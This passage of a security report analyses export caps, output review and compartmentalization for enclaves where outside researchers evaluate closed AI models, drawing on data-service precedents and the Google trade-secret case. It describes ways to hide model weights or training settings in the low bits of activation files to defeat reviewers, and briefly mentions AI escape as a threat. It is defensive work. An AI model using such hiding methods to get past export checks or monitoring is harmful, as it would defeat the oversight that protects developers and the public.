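An enclave could use the same approach for its own rules. A program in the researcher's session could warn that a results table has too many decimal places, that a file contains raw activations, or that an export would use up the project's allowance. Honest researchers would save time, and reviewers could focus on unusual requests. The operator would have to repeat the checks on a machine that the researcher can't alter, because an intruder in the session could make any file appear to pass.

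### Taking trained models out

The closest precedent for exporting data from an environment that holds AI model weights is exporting a machine-learning model that a researcher has trained on confidential records. A hospital might use such a model to predict which patients need urgent care, for example. But the model may have memorised some of the records.

According to GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), some facilities banned trained models because staff didn't know how to check them. GRAIMATTER was an eight-month British project to develop a method for doing so. It considered a researcher who includes personal data by mistake, one who deliberately hides data in the model, and an outsider who attacks the model after its release.

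The full version of the recommendations, from DARE UK, asks facilities to:

- discuss the risks with researchers when they apply;
- keep some of the data back, so that staff can test the model on records it has never seen;
- run several simulated attacks on the model before releasing it;
- have someone with machine-learning expertise judge the results;
- store the software that produced the model, so that an auditor can reproduce it; and
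- charge for the extra work.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a set of programs that runs attacks on trained models. One attack, membership inference, tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so the attack compares the model's confidence with the confidence expected if the record had been left out. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, knowing that someone's record was there would reveal a diagnosis.

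SACRO-ML also runs a worst-case version. It gives the attacker the model's answers for records inside and outside the training data, and tests how well the attacker can learn to tell them apart. A real outsider would have less information, but the test is meant to account for better attacks that someone might invent after the release.

The attribute inference attack takes a record with one value missing, such as a person's age. It tries every possible value and picks the one that makes the model most confident, or gives no answer if the result is unclear. If it fills in the age correctly for 30% of the training records and 20% of the records that staff kept out of training, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something about the people in its training data, and not only general patterns.

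SACRO-ML can also warn researchers before they train a risky model. A decision tree, for instance, sorts people into groups using a series of tests on their data. The usual software allows a group to contain a single person, so the finished tree may describe that person exactly. SACRO-ML's version warns the researcher if the minimum group size is below the facility's limit.

GRAIMATTER found that the safe level for each test depends on the data and the type of model, so an expert has to interpret the results. The evidence behind the tests is still developing. The final report on SACRO cites two 2023 papers that found claims about membership inference were often greatly overstated. Facilities have used the tests on real requests, but the project was confident in its recommendations only for models based on decision trees.

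A facility can avoid deciding whether to export a trained model by keeping it inside and letting outsiders send it questions. Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report* recommends this as the most suitable way to deploy a model. An enclave's operator could do the same with a large autoencoder or a fine-tuned copy of the model.

### What carries over to weights

The simulated attacks are of little use for protecting weights. They test for traces of training records, so a probe could pass all of them and still have pieces of the closed model hidden in its numbers. The advice to store the software is more useful, because the operator needs that software to reproduce the probe.

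Several routine practices of data services transfer better to an enclave. For example, ONS staff check both that an output protects confidential information and that it fits the project's aims. If a researcher's written purpose were to measure a model's refusals, an enclave reviewer could question a request to export 5 gigabytes of activations.

Services also require researchers to produce files that a checker can understand. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service rejects outputs that aren't easy to follow, even if they contain nothing confidential (*HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures*, 2026). An enclave could refuse unexplained binary files under the same rule.

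Charging for checking time encourages small outputs too. Green and colleagues report that France allowed each user 20 free outputs, averaging 30 minutes of checking each. The Netherlands had a free option for results that staff could check in under half an hour. An enclave with a byte budget could also limit review time, since a small file of complicated code may take longer to check than a large table.

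Checkers need training as well. Those at OpenSAFELY take a formal course and must pass an exam, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Around 2,000 people a year take the UK's courses for researchers and checkers. An enclave's reviewers would need a different course, covering common ways to hide data in files and the kinds of results that interpretability research produces.

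The penalties that research data services use would only partly work for an AI developer. According to a fact sheet from ARDC, one of the American centers, researchers at these centers promise confidentiality for life and face legal penalties if they break that promise. A developer can put penalties in a contract and ban a researcher from returning. These measures may deter a visitor with a career to protect, but they wouldn't deter an intruder who uses the visitor's account.

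### Deliberate hiding

Output checkers mainly look for accidental disclosures. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that this is reasonable for ordinary statistics, because hiding records in a table is hard and risky and gains little for researchers, who can already see the records. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has misused these facilities this way.

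That reasoning fails for weights. A researcher who sees one patient's diagnosis can simply remember it, but seeing some of the weights is almost useless, because a thief needs billions of numbers to run the model. Smuggling weights out is therefore worth much more effort. A state that wanted the model could also pay for years of attempts, or break into a researcher's account and hide weights in their files without their knowledge.

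Ritchie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about trained models. They call deliberately hiding data in a model a "meaningful (non-negligible) threat", because a medical image can be valuable as a whole and a model file has room to hide one. They note that computer scientists have demonstrated ways to do this, but managers have no clear method for finding the hidden data. Staff could in theory spot the code that hides it, though Ritchie and colleagues expect that code to be easy to disguise.

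They also point out that models with millions of parameters are too large for a person to check. Text would also be too long to check at the volumes an enclave might allow. At 0.34 gigabytes a day, an enclave could export about 60 million words of plain text. Reading one day's text at 250 words a minute would take 4,000 hours, so the operator would need about 500 full-time readers. Even a sample of 200 agent transcripts, at 50,000 tokens each, would take one person about 500 hours to read.

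Even reading an activation file in full wouldn't help a reviewer much, because a thief could replace the last bit of every 16-bit number in it with a bit of the weights. Each number would change by less than 1%, and any chart the reviewer drew from the file would look the same.

Researchers rarely export trained models, so Ritchie and colleagues think a very detailed review is feasible. An enclave could likewise reserve its most careful checks, such as rerunning the calculation and having a specialist read the code, for the few exports that contain large arrays of numbers.

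### Combining review with a byte cap

Human review is useful even if reviewers miss some hidden data, because the cap limits how much of it can leave. If review restricts a thief to the last bit of each 16-bit number, only one-sixteenth of the exported data can carry stolen material. Under a cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day, stealing a 250-gigabyte payload would then take about 32 years, compared with two years if the thief could use every bit.

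Without a cap, the same trick could work in a day. The thief would need to send 4 terabytes of altered activations, which would take about nine hours over a gigabit cable. Reviewers might notice a request that large, but they could not check every number in it.

The 32-year figure assumes that reviewers catch every cruder method. If a thief labelled a file of compressed weights "activations", a reviewer looking at the numbers might not notice, and the theft would again take two years. Human review is therefore a poor reason to loosen the cap. Rerunning the calculation would catch both tricks, provided that honest results can be reproduced exactly.

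Reviewers are more useful for problems that a cap on export size can't prevent. They can ask why a researcher needs a file, notice that a script reads parts of the model unrelated to the project, or block a report because one paragraph describes the developer's training methods. These tasks require different knowledge, so the two people who check an export should have different backgrounds.

### Data services and AI evaluation

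Recent work on secure data facilities mainly treats AI as something researchers train on confidential records. The University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER* lists 2025 presentations on a successor framework, RELEASE-AI, for managing the risks of that training. In 2026, DARE UK reported on six pilot projects that covered AI development, faster output checking and analysis across several facilities. It doesn't list outside evaluation of closed AI models among the areas covered. The pilots found that governance, policy and coordination held back expansion more than technology did.

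The same difficulty would probably arise if a developer asked a statistics office to host its weights. The developer would have to trust another organisation with a file worth stealing, and the office would need expensive processors and protection against attackers its security was never designed to stop. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI avoid these problems by bringing the evaluators to the developer.

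A data service could more easily lend an AI developer the staff who check its results than the use of its building. These staff usually have no stake in whether the findings are flattering, whereas Anthropic itself rules on redactions to METR's report. A small panel with members from outside the company could review exports and disputed redactions under written rules, and report how many it refused. The developer would still control the cap on outgoing data. The panel's refusal rate would also give other enclaves a figure that is missing from OpenSAFELY's statistics.

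## Secrets too small for a byte limit to stop

An export cap protects the weights because they are large. Much of what a rival would like to learn from an AI developer is small, such as the settings for a training run, the mix of texts in the training data, or a few lines of code. A researcher could send these out in an ordinary report or remember them. The 2024 essay *Lock down the labs*, from Situational Awareness, treated weights and "algorithmic secrets" as separate assets and argued that protection for the algorithms was overdue. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* called such secrets a "much harder payload to secure".

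### How small a training recipe is

The table gives rough sizes for plain text. The last column assumes the two-year cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day.

| What leaves | Arithmetic | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line change to the loss function | 49 characters | 49 bytes | 0.01 seconds |
| A data mixture with 50 sources | 50 × 30 bytes | 1.5 KB | 0.4 seconds |
| A full list of 200 training settings | 200 × 40 bytes | 8 KB | 2 seconds |
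| 3,000 lines of training code | 3,000 × 40 bytes | 120 KB | 30 seconds |

The loss function is the formula that scores the model's errors during training. A real change to it can be as short as this:

`loss += 1e-4 * logits.logsumexp(-1).pow(2).mean()`

The line adds a penalty, called z-loss, that keeps the model's raw scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable.

No workable cap would protect secrets of this size. To make stealing the 8-kilobyte list take two years, the operator would have to limit exports to 11 bytes a day. A separate allowance of 1 megabyte a day for written findings would fit 125 copies of the list. A thief may not need to export anything, because most settings have standard values and the thief would only have to remember the unusual ones.

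A complete published recipe isn't much longer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, use OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, to represent what was publicly known in 2025. A footnote of about 190 characters names the main changes since OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, including z-loss. Another of the changes, RMSNorm, divides every number in a list x₁, …, x_d by

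√((x₁² + … + x_d²) ÷ d)

which keeps the lists at a similar scale from layer to layer. QK-norm applies the same kind of rescaling to the lists that a model compares when it works out which earlier words matter. An engineer who had never heard of these methods would need a line or two on each, so the core of the recipe would fit on one page, or about 3 kilobytes.

Patel and Han trained small models using recipes from different years and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest budget, the 2019 recipe needed 3.7 times as much computing as the 2025 recipe to reach the same performance.

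### What a recipe is worth

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government for help against spying, so he had a reason to stress their value.

At least one older example fits his figure. Chinchilla scaling, the rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about twenty tokens per parameter, takes one sentence to state. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models, compared with the rule that developers are thought to have followed before. A saving of that size would reduce the cost of a $200 million training run to $54 million. The rule has been public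 since 2022, but if a developer had kept it secret, it would have been worth $146 million on a single run of that size.

Estimates of overall progress are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how many times less computing developers need each year to train a model of the same ability, ranging from 1.1 to 300. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Progress is hard to measure because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree much more closely, with the computing needed halving every 6 to 8 months, or falling by a factor of about 3 to 4 each year.

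If the computing needed for training falls by a factor of g each year, a thief who catches up by t years cuts their training bill by a factor of g^t. The next table applies this to a thief who is six months behind and plans a $200 million training run.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Computing saved by catching up six months | Cost of the run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 29% | $141 million |
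| 10 times | 68% | $63 million |
| 50 times | 86% | $28 million |

These savings assume that the thief gets everything the leader knows. One stolen method would provide only some of the savings, and the share depends on where the progress comes from. Researchers began to disagree about the source of progress in 2025.

### The dispute over what drives progress

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) that better training data accounts for most algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it now written by other models.

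Gundlach and colleagues offered a different explanation in November. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most innovations had cut the computing needed by less than half. The researchers could explain a 3,360-fold gain, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it came from two changes, Chinchilla scaling and the switch from an older kind of network called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

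Both changes help more as training runs grow. In a tiny run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, all the innovations together might reduce the computation needed by a factor of only about 20. The larger figure is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's author finds the idea persuasive but notes that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

Patel and Han's experiment supports Millidge, at least for small models. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But their largest runs used less than a thousandth of the computing that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, and the leading models used even more. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for big models, and that many recipe changes were valuable mainly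 because they made big training runs possible.

An export cap would help only if the valuable part is the data itself. At 2 bytes per token, a collection of 10 trillion tokens takes up 20 terabytes, more than most models. The instructions for filtering it are much smaller, and a thief could apply them to public web pages. Patel and Han mention one filtering technique, which is to train a small program to predict which texts will improve a model.

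If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable secrets may be even smaller. They note that an innovation that depends on scale can look unimpressive in small tests, so a developer may have to pay for large runs to find out whether it works. The result is a yes or a no, and a rival that already has the idea would need only that one bit to avoid repeating the experiment.

### What a thief still needs

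A developer who knows the recipe for a leading model still needs enough computing to train it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of computing used in training, which grew about 5,000-fold for the best models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough computing to use them.

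Company secrets mattered more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing than others for the same score. This need not conflict with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms help most at large scale, because they studied methods that nearly everyone has since adopted, while Mertens and colleagues measured the remaining differences between companies. The data from Mertens and colleagues end before much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning, so company secrets may play a larger part at the frontier now.

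Skill is another obstacle. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after they allowed for release date, a company's most efficient models got about 41 times as much from their computing as its least efficient ones. A company presumably knows its own recipes, so something else must explain most of that gap, such as experimentation or a model's specialisation. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a transformer on large batches of text with SGD, an older method for adjusting the weights. Another group, however, had found settings that made SGD work almost as well as the usual method.

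That example also shows that the skill needed to find good settings offers limited protection. Finding them takes experience and many failed runs, but the finished list is small enough to send in an email.

The gains from separate improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total gain was 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. A thief who already has a good recipe may therefore gain less from a stolen trick than its inventor did. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some tricks suit one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software, so they may not transfer at all.

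A stolen recipe would therefore be most useful to rival developers and states that already have large data centers and experienced engineers. A lone visitor could do little with it except sell it to them.

### The theft of Google's documents

The best-documented theft of AI trade secrets involved documents about computing infrastructure rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's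 technology.

At 3 kilobytes of text per page, 2,000 pages take up 6 megabytes, which a cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day would let through in 25 minutes. Even if diagrams raised the average to 100 kilobytes per page, all 2,000 pages would fit within one day's cap. Ding took nearly a year, averaging about six pages a day, so an alarm based on volume would have had little to detect.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described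 the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing.

The case shows how easily an insider can remove valuable documents, but it is poor evidence of what the documents were worth to a thief. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them", transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Nobody has shown that the theft led to a competing supercomputer.

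### Keys, software flaws and dangerous answers

Small secrets also include access keys, which are unrelated to how a developer trains its models. A key is even smaller than a training recipe, and its value depends on what it opens. In December 2024, the US Treasury disclosed that a state-linked hacker had used a stolen key to get past security and reach unclassified data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

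Keys are easier to protect than recipes because the operator can replace them. If a key expires after an hour, a visitor who memorises it and leaves can't use it once that hour has passed.

A model that is good at computer security can produce new secrets. If it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, an attacker needs only the program's name, the flaw's location and an input that triggers it, which together might take up 2 kilobytes. The flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users install a fix, so the operator should send the details to the software's maintainers first and hold back any other export that mentions them. Until the fix is out, only the people working on it need to see the transcript.

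A dangerous answer may keep its value for much longer. Five hundred tokens of instructions for making a weapon take up about 2 kilobytes as text, and no later update makes them harmless. The risk is greatest when evaluators work with a model whose safety filters are off, which may be necessary to measure its knowledge. Evaluators can have experts grade the answers inside the enclave and export only the grades. Grades from 1 to 5 for 100 answers take up 100 bytes. The operator should turn the filters off only for studies that require it.

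### Keeping recipes out of sight

The simplest way to protect a recipe is not to show it to visitors. A researcher who measures how often a model lies doesn't need to know how the developer mixed its training data. Someone studying fine-tuning needs to choose the examples and see the resulting model, but the operator can run the training program as a service and hide its code and default settings. Any AI assistant in the enclave also needs limits, because if it can search the developer's internal code and documents, a visitor can ask it for the recipe.

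Some details will remain visible. An interpretability researcher has to be able to see how many layers a model has and how they connect. An assessor who looks for misbehaviour in a training run has to know a lot about that run. OpenAI's embedded assessors may receive source code and training data if their work requires it. Hiding the training recipe from every outsider would therefore rule out some of the most useful assessments.

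The developer can still limit how many people see each part. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats this practice, called compartmentalization, as the central measure for protecting such secrets. RAND argues that computer security alone is not enough, because someone can pass on an insight in a short conversation or read it off a screen.

Limiting the number of people matters more for a recipe than for weights, because one leak is enough to lose the whole secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

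1 − 0.999^n

For 1,000 people, this is 63%. For 30 people, it is 3%.

Secrecy also harms research, since people who can't discuss their work don't hear each other's ideas or catch each other's mistakes. RAND's full report defines five levels of protection for insights, each matched to a class of attacker. The lower levels mostly extend what companies already do. The higher ones require isolated systems and buildings, more intensive checks on staff and, in RAND's words, "substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices". RAND leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify these measures.

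The SL5 standard also treats the theft of algorithms as a distinct threat. The assets listed in its *Threat model* include the weights and, separately, research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models. According to its *Security Architecture Overview*, the rules for a building depend on whether the organisation is guarding only weights and keys, or also wants to prevent sabotage, escapes by AI models and the theft of algorithms. A building designed only to protect weights may therefore be inadequate for protecting algorithms.

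### Review, vetting and contracts

Content review can catch secret settings that a researcher includes in a report without realising they are sensitive. But reviewers have to know which details are secret, so they could leak them too. Developers can reduce this risk by telling reviewers which categories to look for, such as learning rates or data proportions, without giving them the actual values.

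Reviewers are much less likely to stop a deliberate leak. The 8-kilobyte list of settings contains 64,000 bits, which a thief could hide by storing one bit in the last bit of each of 64,000 numbers. The activations of four tokens at a single layer of a model with a width of 16,384 would be enough, since they contain 65,536 numbers. Recreating the file on a clean machine would remove the hidden list, but not anything the researcher has memorized.

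The remaining measures are aimed at people. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Staff at the lowest level go through basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the highest level, the checks include interviews with the person and their references, and some restrictions continue after the job ends. The draft also requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. A second person might notice someone photographing a screen, but not someone reading it carefully.

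What people take shortly before they leave deserves particular attention. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk report in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* that many recent disputes involve material that employees allegedly took in their last days before joining a competitor. An enclave's operator could review a visitor's exports again when the project ends and cancel the visitor's access the same day.

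A contract should define the protected details narrowly. A general ban on discussing how the developer trains its models would protect training recipes, but it could stop an evaluator from reporting that training had made a model deceptive. The evaluator can usually describe the problem without giving the settings that caused it.

Legal penalties are a fairly weak deterrent for anyone with a wealthy buyer. Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each trade-secret count and received less than one year in total. Governments can also sanction the businesses involved. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the United States did this in October 2026 to five Chinese entities linked to Ding. Such measures may make stolen secrets harder to sell, but a developer can't make a recipe secret again once a rival has read it.
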